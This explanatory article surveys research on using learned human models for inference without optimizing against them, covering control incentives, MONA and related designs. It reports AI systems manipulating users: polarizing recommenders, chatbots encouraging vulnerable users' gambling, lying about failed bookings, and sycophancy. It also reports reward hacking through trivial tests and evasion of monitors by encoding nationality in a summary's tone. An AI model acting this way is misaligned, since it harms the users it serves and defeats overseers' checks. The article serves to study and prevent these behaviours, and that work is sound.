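# Using a learned human model for inference while keeping it out of optimization

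## Predicting people and optimizing against the prediction

A learned human model is trained on data about people to predict their choices, judgements or reactions. Recommender systems use such models to predict what a visitor will click, and chatbot developers use them to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A system can use the model to infer what a person wants from what she does, and then help her get it. It can also use the model to predict how she would react to each action it might take, and choose the one it predicts would produce the reaction its objective rewards. Some AI safety researchers study whether a designer can allow the first use and prevent the second.

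### Terms from reinforcement learning

Most of the proposed designs come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment and learns from a numerical score. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. A reward is the number that follows an action. The return adds up the rewards from some moment onward, and multiplies each one by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

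G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Ordinary training pushes the policy toward the highest expected return, so the discount factor γ determines how much future rewards influence the agent's choices. The book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. The agent therefore has a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. At γ = 0, the agent is completely myopic, meaning that only the immediate reward counts.

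A designer can get a policy through planning or model-free learning. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) explains that planning needs known models of transitions and rewards, while model-free learning goes directly from samples of experience to a policy. A planner uses its model to predict which state and reward will follow each action, so it can compare courses of action before taking any. A model-free agent tries actions, and training makes those that preceded high returns more likely.

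### One model, two uses

Inference use means using the human model to estimate what a person wants or believes. Nobody can observe wants directly, only choices, ratings and remarks, so the estimate depends on an assumption about how wants turn into behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, relies on such an assumption. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that if the assumed account of how people form preferences is poor, the system risks learning a poor approximation of what they value.

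Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give a detailed example of inference in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represent a user's preferences as a vector u and each item of content as a vector x, and take the item's value to the user to be the product uᵀx. They assume a known rule that links preferences to choices. Then they train a neural network on logged histories of what a recommender showed and what users picked. The network outputs a belief about the user's current preferences, the rule turns that belief into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network to make predicted choices match the real ones. Because the logs don't record preferences, the network learns to infer the preferences that best explain users' choices.

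The same network can also run forwards. Given a list of items from a recommender that hasn't been deployed, it can sample a predicted choice, which is then added to the user's history before the next round. Enough rounds produce a forecast of how the user's preferences would drift under the new recommender. Carroll and colleagues want this forecast so that designers can inspect a recommender before release. But a program searching for the recommender with the most clicks could use the same loop to select one that shifts users toward tastes that are easy to satisfy.

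A system uses a human model for optimization when it chooses actions because of the human response they will produce. Whether the model is being used for optimization or inference depends on what the surrounding program does with its output, and nothing inside the network marks the difference. Developers already optimize against learned models of user behaviour when they use them as simulators to train recommenders.

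In RLHF, developers fit a model to predict people's judgements, then train the chatbot to score well on that model. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the core of the method as a model of human preferences that acts as the reward function. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that, without constraints on behaviour, a system trained this way likely has an incentive to win its raters' approval by any available means, including manipulation.

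Optimizing against a prediction of how people will behave is often harmless. The designer of an auction or a scheme for sharing a common fund wants rules that people will respond to well, and *Deep mechanism design* discusses methods that learn to predict participants' behaviour for this purpose. Problems arise when a person's response is also the measure of success. A system can then raise its score by serving that person better or by changing how they judge it, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

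### The two-round adviser

In a made-up example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a software adviser answers a user's questions in two rounds, and she rates it after each. The adviser can either inform her or lull her into an uncritical mood. Informing her earns a rating of 5 in each round. Lulling her earns a 4 in round one, because she learns less, but makes her give any answer a 9 in round two.

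| First-round action | Rating, round one | Rating, round two | Return (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Lull | 4 | 9 | 13 |

An adviser that maximizes return lulls her, because lulling returns 13 and informing returns 10. With a discount factor γ, lulling returns 4 + 9γ and informing returns 5 + 5γ, so the adviser lulls her for any γ above 1/4 and informs her at γ = 0. Lulling is never the better answer to her question. It increases return only through its effect on her human state, meaning whatever in a person affects later judgements, such as preferences, beliefs, moods and habits.

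A planner with a learned human model would find the lulling plan by calculation, because the model would predict the 4 and then the 9. An adviser without the model would learn the same plan by trial and error. At first it picks at random. Episodes that open with lulling return 13, while those that open with informing return 10, or 9 if the adviser happens to lull in the second round. Training raises the probability of whatever preceded above-average returns, so lulling becomes more common until the adviser does little else. No part of this program describes the user or predicts her mood, because her ratings provide all the information that training needs.

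So removing the explicit human model does not keep human modeling out of optimization if the designer still trains against people's responses. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. They say that because the way users' preferences change is part of the environment, the system must model it at least implicitly to maximize reward.

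Carroll and colleagues give a toy example with the same structure as the adviser case but higher stakes. A system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later exposure at +100. His ratings sum to zero after two exposures and are positive in total from the third onward. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general version for settings where a person can be in one of two states of mind and the system can move her from the first to the second with certainty and permanently. If the average rating attainable after the change exceeds the best average attainable without it, then with a long enough horizon, maximizing her ratings as she gives them always favours making the change, because the higher average eventually outweighs any initial loss in ratings, however large.

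How far trained systems actually learn such strategies is a question for experiments. What the arithmetic settles is which way the training pushes.

### Causal influence diagrams and the test for a control incentive

A designer will not know the exact ratings, so an analysis that depended on them would be of little use. Causal influence diagrams avoid this problem by recording only what affects what. Each diagram is a graph without loops. Its arrows represent causal influence, and each node is a decision, a utility (one of the quantities that make up the agent's score) or some other variable.

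Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short. Loosely, an agent has one over a variable if it could score higher by changing that variable through its action. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive over a variable X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility, meaning that the agent's action can affect X and X can affect the score.

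In the adviser's diagram, one arrow runs from the first answer to the first rating. Another runs from the first answer to the user's later state, and a third runs from that state to the second rating. Her later state is therefore on a path from action to score, so the test flags it. Her state before the conversation also affects her ratings, but no arrow leads to it from the adviser's actions, so the adviser has no control incentive over it.

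Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a recommender that earns reward for clicks. Its posts shift the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks, so her opinions are on the path from posts to reward. Their remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of her preferences predicts, instead of her real clicks. Posts still shift her opinions, but those shifts no longer affect the reward. The recommender keeps a control incentive over predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts she would like.

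This is about the smallest system that separates the two uses of a human model. The model does all the estimating of what the user wants, but the system gains nothing by changing her. This holds only if the predictor forecasts what the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts on her opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how each post would do if the system offered that post on its own.

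The formal definition behind the graph is a counterfactual. Take an optimal policy and leave everything as it is, except that X takes the value it would have had under some other action d. If U is the total score and X_d is that altered value of X, the agent has a control incentive over X when, for every optimal policy and given what the agent observes,

E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U].

To apply this to the adviser, assume it informs in round two whatever happens, so its only decision is the first move. The optimal first move is to lull, which gives a total of 13 points. If the adviser still lulls but the user is put in the state that informing would have left her in, the total is 4 + 5 = 9. The 4-point difference comes entirely from the effect of lulling on her state.

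The definition also covers incentives that do not show in behaviour. Suppose a lulled user rated everything 5.5 instead of 9. Lulling would then total 9.5 and informing 10, so the adviser would inform. But if it could inform her and still have her lulled, it would collect 5 + 5.5 = 10.5. The adviser therefore still has a control incentive, and it informs her only because lulling would lower the rest of its score. An adviser with more answers to choose from might find one that lulls her without that loss.

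*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) draws a related distinction between incentives that are present (the behaviour would raise performance), revealed (the learner would learn the behaviour, given enough capacity and training) and pursued (the learner engages in the behaviour). If a system behaves well during testing, it is not pursuing the incentive in those tests, but this is only weak evidence about whether the incentive is present.

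Everitt and colleagues list several limits of the graphical test. It doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. It needs the right causal graph, and a missing arrow can make it rule out an incentive it would otherwise flag. Its results cover one decision at a time, so to handle longer interactions, an analyst has to fix a policy for the later decisions or treat the choice of a whole policy as the one decision.

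An agent with no incentive to change a person may still change her as a side effect. Krueger and colleagues think this is often better than giving the agent an incentive to keep her as she is, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence, and a system shouldn't work to prevent that.

### What each design takes away

Lulling pays because several things hold at once, and each proposed design removes a different one of them.

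| Design | What it removes | The adviser under this design |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic approval | Credit for later effects | It compares 5 with 4 in round one and informs |
| Decoupled approval | The link between an action and its own feedback | A lulled user's 9 goes to whichever action she happens to be judging, so it favours none |
| Planning with the person's state held fixed | The path through the person | Lulling scores 4 + 5 = 9 and loses to 10 |
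| Penalty on induced preference change | The profit from changing her | Lulling scores 13 minus the penalty, and any penalty above 3 makes informing win |
| Prediction only | The act of choosing | The system forecasts her ratings and a person picks the answer |
| No human model | The human model itself | The system never sees her ratings or other data about people |

The first two designs change how training uses feedback. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train each action only on its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how good the action is, given its expected later benefits. They concede that the agent still has an incentive to influence that judgement, for instance by making a rater think an action will turn out well. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent learn from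 approval of an action sampled independently of the one it takes, so that an action that corrupts the feedback does not benefit from it. Neither design requires anyone to model how the person changes.

Holding the person's state fixed and penalizing change both require the human model. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) scores an action by its effects with the person's state set to what it would have been under a default action. Beyond a single time step, experiments cannot in general identify these effects, so the designer has to compute them inside a causal model. The penalty that Carroll and colleagues propose for recommenders likewise compares the preferences a recommender would induce with those the user would otherwise have had, and they estimate both with their learned preference model. Scoring the adviser properly under either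 design requires knowing what lulling does to the user and what she would have been like without it. An adviser would need the same knowledge to lull her well. Both designs therefore keep the full human model and rely on the planner's objective to prevent manipulation.

The designs in the last two rows of the table give up more. A system that only predicts leaves the choice of action to someone else, though publishing a forecast can change what people do. Without a human model, a system cannot work out what a particular reader will fall for or what she wants.

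## What systems learn when human responses are the target

Researchers have mostly used simulated people to test whether systems learn strategies like lulling, because training a system on real users until it manipulates them would be expensive and hard to justify.

### A recommender that polarizes its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies user tampering, in which a recommender changes a user's opinions to get more engagement from her later. The paper's test compares the recommender's policy with the one the same algorithm would have learned if recommendations didn't affect users' preferences. If the two policies would ever recommend different things, the recommender's policy exploits tampering.

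In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender picks 30 articles in a row for one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point per click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking anything else. The simulation includes one way to influence users, based on field research about polarization. Showing a user articles from the opposing side gradually makes her more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a maximum of 75%. The recommender keeps a tally of what it showed and what she clicked, but has no variable for her opinions.

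The recommender was trained with Q-learning, which estimates the return that follows each action in each state. For about the first quarter of the session, left-wing users got mostly centrist and left-wing articles, long enough for their clicks to reveal which way they leaned. They then got mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, they got mainly left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped. The simulation offered no way to polarize centrists, and the recommender gave them what they already liked.

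Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks, so doing it eight times loses 2.4. If those eight articles polarize her as far as possible, each later left-wing article earns an extra 0.35 expected clicks, or 5.25 over the last 15. To tamper with her preferences this way, the recommender must first infer which side she is on, and any recommender needs the same inference to serve her.

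Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulation, so their result is evidence about the learning algorithm and only weak evidence about real readers. The algorithm consistently learned to make users easier to please when it had a way to do so, as did recommenders in the 2022 simulations of Carroll and colleagues. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck to the source with the best click rate, performed about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as evidence that a recommender could do well without tampering. The comparison is imperfect, though, because ten random picks include about three from the opposing side, which polarize the user a little by accident.

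They also doubt that the predicted-click reward from Everitt and colleagues is ready for use. If a user becomes interested in politics on her own, a recommender using a model of her old tastes won't show her political articles. Updating the model from her later clicks would fix that, but the recommender also influences those clicks.

### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

A chatbot has more ways to influence its raters than a system that chooses among three news sources. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate each reply from 1 to 10. After each batch of conversations, they treated the top-scoring sixteenth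 as having received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down. They then used the algorithm Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make replies like the liked ones more probable and replies like the disliked ones less probable. They repeated this cycle with the updated chatbot until ratings stopped rising.

They built four settings in which a harmful reply could please the user.

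| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking help, with a booking tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | A good experience after taking the step | To leave out the risks |
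| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations, but harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training. The same happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards.

Conversations in the therapy and political settings ended after one reply, so the chatbot didn't need credit for later rewards to learn these behaviours. It exploited the way some users already rated, without having to change their preferences. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming, and keep the word tampering for deeper and more lasting effects on a person. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 would stop lulling but not this kind of gaming. The advice setting comes closer to lulling, since the chatbot's reply influences what the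 user does, which influences her next rating. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to 10 steps, training became unstable and harm didn't increase much, so they have little evidence on longer-term influence.

Many people would not reward a therapist for encouraging their gambling, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mix of vulnerable and other users. Each user had a short profile, which for vulnerable users included traits such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while treating everyone else properly.

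In further tests, where half the users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to identify them without the word "gullible". When the only clue was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to go by colour. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to rely on how the conversation went, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the rest. The chatbot learned to infer which users would reward harm because doing so raised its ratings, even though nobody gave it a human model or asked it to build one.

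Safeguards had mixed results. Adding standard safety-training data to every round did little, even when it made up 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to filter out harmful conversations before each update. This often reduced harm, but the chatbot sometimes shifted to behaviour that the judge missed. In the booking setting, it stopped lying about the booking and began steering users away from the trip. The judge missed this even though it could see the failed tool call and had instructions to count hiding an error as deception. In therapy conversations, the judge caught most of the flagrant material, but the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful habits because borderline cases got through.

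Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the harmful behaviour the chatbot had learned in training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, which could give a developer false confidence.

No real people rated replies in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. But they argue that a small minority of users who rate this way would be enough to cause the problem. For evidence from people, they cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF can lead language models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions.

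### The GPT-4o update

The following spring, a milder version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began reversing it three days later.

OpenAI trains its chatbots on a weighted mix of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy,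 because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it followed the users' reaction over the testers' concerns. Users' approval had helped train the model and then helped clear it for release, so the release check shared a weakness with the training target.

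This evidence comes from real ratings in a deployed system, but OpenAI changed several things at once and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. It also does not report that the model singled out vulnerable users, as the chatbot of Williams and colleagues did.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That would help where people come to regret advice they liked at first, but it could also make matters worse, because the two-round adviser lulls its user only when later ratings count.

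### Simulated users inside the training loop

Some developers now train assistants against simulated users on purpose. Simulators are cheap, and they spare people from dealing with half-trained models. They also make it practical to reward an assistant for what happens later in a conversation. Ordinary RLHF scores one reply at a time, so an assistant has little reason to ask what the user wants before it writes a draft. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by what follows from it:

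score(reply) = E[R(conversation so far, reply, later turns)]

A language model simulates the user for the next few turns, and a reward function, R, scores the whole conversation. R adds task success, such as whether the finished code passes its tests, to another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty for length. In simulated document editing, this training raised the engagement rating from 0.46 to 0.92. In a study with 201 real people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%. The trained assistant sometimes asked for clarification it didn't need. In a separate test, it answered unambiguous questions directly 72% of the time, compared with 90% for its base model.

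This design creates a control incentive because the assistant's reply affects the simulated user's next messages, which in turn affect the assistant's score. A clarifying question earns reward this way by getting the user to reveal what she wants. Flattery can also earn reward this way if it makes her easier to satisfy.

The harm this incentive can do depends on what the score measures. Flattering a user can raise an engagement rating, but it won't make broken code pass its tests. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) again takes the reward directly from the simulated user's reaction, as Williams and colleagues did. It reports that assistants trained this way did better than ones trained on an outside judge's scores, while using less computation. The comparison used WildBench, a benchmark built from real people's requests to chatbots.

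A poor simulator creates a different problem, because an assistant can improve with it without improving much with people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by changing only the simulated user. One assistant trained against a language model told to role-play a user. Its score with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but in a study with 283 people it won only 50.6% of comparisons with its starting version. Another assistant, trained against a simulator the researchers had fine-tuned on what real people typed to chatbots, won 58.1%.

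*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes "user-simulator hacking", in which training reward stays high while the agent gets worse at its task. This happened when the simulated user's replies were too predictable, and more varied replies helped. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that if a simulator tends to agree with an assistant's mistakes, the assistant can learn to get the simulator to agree instead of completing the task. The paper proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users.

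Developers have good reason to want better simulators of human responses. When Suh and colleagues enlarged their fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistant's win rate over the original on WildBench rose from 68.4% to 75.0%. Developers of recommender systems can draw on far larger records of human responses. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a language model, built from the logs of 2.5 million users, that predicts whether a given person will like, share or dislike an item. Its developers train it to write an analysis of the person's preferences before predicting their reaction, and they use the predictions to guide reinforcement learning. Inferences about what the person wants are therefore used to optimize how they respond.

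More accurate simulators keep an assistant from learning strategies that work only on inaccurate ones, but not strategies that also work on people. A simulator that faithfully reproduced human gullibility would let an assistant learn to exploit it before interacting with any users.

The studies by Wu and colleagues and by Suh and colleagues show that training against simulated users can produce assistants that real people prefer. Both used writing tasks and relied mainly on participants' ratings or choices, which a manipulative assistant could also sway in its favor. The time participants saved with *CollabLLM* is better evidence of real help, since flattery would not obviously make anyone finish sooner.

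Simulation can also inform the judge. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators see a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it. Across three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings served users better than training on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. A false claim to have booked a flight should get a low rating, as long as the simulation runs until the user finds she has no ticket. But hindsight would not protect Bob, the user a system turned into a conspiracy theorist, because by then he would approve of what it had shown him.

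## Optimizing one step at a time for a far-sighted judge's approval

With hindsight feedback, as in *RLHS*, a judge rates an action after seeing its actual or simulated outcome. A judge can also rate an action on what she expects it to lead to, before seeing any consequences. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed approval-directed agents, which learn from an overseer's approval of their actions instead of from outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training objective they could test, and published it in January 2025 as Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). They describe its target as similar to that of Christiano's proposal. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, describes the agent as optimizing each action against "a human's sense of whether those actions are generally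 good".

### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) looks for a policy whose action a in state s maximizes

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that arrive later. MONA drops the later rewards and puts a number from an overseer in their place:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Both ordinary RL and MONA can train agents to act with foresight. An ordinary RL agent learns it from what followed similar actions during training, while a MONA agent learns it from what the overseer expects to follow. MONA therefore gives a strategy no extra reward for a later benefit that the overseer did not foresee.

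A third option for the two-round adviser shows what the approval is for. Suppose the adviser can open with a clarifying question. The user finds this tiresome and rates it 2, but her reply lets the adviser give an answer in round two that deserves a 9. An overseer at the company that built the adviser understands why the question helps and expects it to raise the next rating from 5 to 9, so she gives it an approval of 4. She sees no reason to expect lulling the user to help, so she gives that 0.

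| First-round action | Rating, round one | Rating, round two | Return (γ = 1) | Approval | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Lull | 4 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 4 |
| Ask | 2 | 9 | 11 | 4 | 6 |

An adviser that maximizes return lulls the user. A purely myopic adviser, with no approval term, informs her, because informing has an immediate reward of 5 and the other actions have 4 and 2. Under MONA, the adviser asks the question. For this to happen, the overseer only has to see no benefit in lulling. She doesn't have to know that it is harmful, or even notice it. This is the method's main attraction, because the usual remedy for reward hacking is to spot the bad behaviour and change the reward, which fails when nobody spots it.

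Suppose the adviser can also give a flattering answer that the user immediately rates 7. That is higher than the 5 for informing and the 6 for asking, and the rating doesn't depend on a second round. The overseer could prevent the flattery by marking it down more than 1 point, but only if she recognized it as flattery. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't fix sycophancy in individual replies, which is the kind that Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned.

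### Which control incentives disappear

Farquhar and colleagues analyse MONA with the path test for control incentives. Under this test, an agent has an incentive to control anything on a path from its action to its score. They prove that an ordinary RL agent choosing an action at step i has an incentive to control the states and rewards at that step and every later one. A MONA agent has an incentive to control the state, reward and approval at step i, but not later states or rewards.

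The proof is short. Under ordinary RL, the action affects the current state, which affects the next, and so on to the last reward, which counts toward the score. Under MONA, later rewards don't count toward the score for this action, so no path through a later state leads to that score. In the adviser's case, the user's mood in round two is no longer on a path to the score, but her reaction in round one and the overseer's opinion of the answer still are.

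The predicted-click recommender that Everitt and colleagues proposed is a special case of MONA that drops the environment's reward and gets its approval signal from a learned human model.

The theorem covers what training rewards, but an agent could still carry out a multi-step hack without being rewarded for it. If the first half of a hack happens to score well on its own, a myopic agent may learn it by accident and then exploit the result. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a search for such plans, because long schemes that look good but turn out badly are hard to find by luck. They also warn that a model might pursue reward hacks because of a "character" its developers instilled by other means.

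### Three experiments

The experiments compared MONA with ordinary RL on multi-step reward hacks, which require at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone. Within each experiment, both methods used the same feedback at every step, but only ordinary RL also counted rewards from later steps toward earlier ones.

**Test-driven development.** Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, each with an input and the expected output. A frozen copy of the model, which training didn't change, scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote a program and earned points for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. It could cheat by writing tests that were correct but too easy.

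After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary RL was cheating heavily. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later, it wrote programs that returned a constant. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on hidden tests. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Its measured reward was lower, but it did much better on the hidden tests.

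Gemini was already good at problems like these, so Farquhar and colleagues left room for improvement by telling it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this affected its learning in subtle ways. In the second step, the agent can also write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output. MONA does not address this hack, which requires no planning in the first step.

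**Loan applications.** The same model reviewed invented requests for a $5,000 loan. In the first step, it summarized the application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor (another frozen copy of Gemini) penalized any mention of nationality. In the second step, it saw only its own summary and chose to accept or reject, earning +1 if it matched the label in the data and −1 if it didn't. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that cash flow predicted the label 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100% of the time, with every Welsh applicant labeled "accept" and every English applicant labeled "reject". An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

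The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The agent trained with ordinary RL scored higher, although the monitor almost never penalized it. That agent had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the summary praised her very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. In a wider test, they switched applicants' nationality but kept the original labels. The performance of the agent trained with ordinary RL fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

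In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The results were much the same, and the agent trained with ordinary RL still kept nationality out of its wording and encoded it in the tone. This suggests that the monitor's penalty wasn't what taught the agent to hide what it was doing. They think the model was already unlikely to mention nationality before this training began, so it seldom tried doing so and found the hidden method first. The case for MONA still holds, because the reward for a biased summary comes from the loan decision, and MONA doesn't pass that reward back to the first step.

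**Camera Dropbox.** The third experiment used a 4 × 4 grid world, where the researchers could vary how far ahead the agent optimized. The agent earns a point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera's view with one box, then push both into the hole for two points.

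Farquhar and colleagues based approval for each action on how well a policy that solves the task as intended would do afterwards. In some runs, they added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. At longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, it had to look further ahead to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking.

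In a further test, the agent always blocked the camera at the start of training, and training with MONA removed this behavior. This suggests that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

In these experiments, the agent exploited its own tests, its own summary or a camera, and the judges were frozen language models or a formula, so the agent had no person to influence. The experiments support the claim that a one-step objective stops an agent from setting up its own later rewards. They don't test whether a human overseer would approve of the right actions, or how easily an agent could influence that overseer.

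### Where the approval comes from

In the loan experiment, the only feedback on the summary was the monitor's score. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a richer form of approval: they gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. Although the agent still optimized only one step, it learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to tone. MONA had removed the agent's incentive to influence its own later steps, but the agent still had an incentive to influence the frozen copy, whose decision determined the approval.

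The adviser's score changes in the same way if approval comes from a forecast of the user's next rating. Lulling raises that rating from 5 to 9, so its approval becomes 4 and its MONA score becomes 4 + 4 = 8, which beats asking at 6 and informing at 5. An accurate learned human model would produce this forecast, and the better it predicted the user's response to being lulled, the more fully it would restore the incentive to lull her. *CollabLLM* scores each reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation, so it has this problem even though it scores every reply separately.

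A theorem in the same paper leads to a similar conclusion. It shows that MONA finds an optimal policy for the original long-term objective if the approval equals the expected later reward under the best possible policy. Farquhar and colleagues present this as proof that MONA can match ordinary RL when the overseer's foresight is good enough. But if the original reward is flawed and the best policy for it is a hack, this approval will lead MONA to the hack too.

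The overseer therefore has to base her approval on whether the action seems good to her, without using what happened afterwards. In the most cautious version, she asks whether the action would help if she had to finish the task herself. This limits the agent to plans she could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that she should often instead estimate how useful the action is assuming the agent will continue, without seeing what it does next. People can often evaluate a plan that they couldn't have devised or executed.

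The overseer could also delegate the estimate to a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team. But traders in a market on the loan decisions might notice nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. She would then approve the summary without knowing why they predicted it. For the same reason, a human model that informs her judgement should predict things that bear on whether an action is good, such as whether the user will understand an answer. If it predicts how the overseer will rate later answers, MONA starts to optimize her reactions again.

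Farquhar and colleagues also compare their approach with hindsight feedback like that in *RLHS*, which can correct sycophancy in single replies. They argue that for very capable future systems, it would be safer to keep outcomes out of the feedback and handle single-step hacks by giving overseers better tools for judging individual actions.

### A learned judge

The approval in Camera Dropbox was unrealistically good, because Farquhar and colleagues computed it from a policy that already behaved as intended. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, set out to see what happens when the judge has to learn. Heath first examined the results data released with MONA, from runs that used PPO, a standard RL algorithm. Agents trained with ordinary RL hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, they hacked the reward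 0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures confirm the original findings, but Heath did not repeat the runs at full length.

Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers. One predicted the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it was part of a hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. With the best version of this judge, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

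Heath's agents trained for only 768 to 3,072 steps, while the original runs took around a million. The best result came from a run of 1,536 steps, and most configurations had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, and that longer training might have produced either a competent agent or a cheating one. We therefore can't infer much from the 0% about whether learned approval is safe, or from the 11.9% about how capable it would eventually make an agent.

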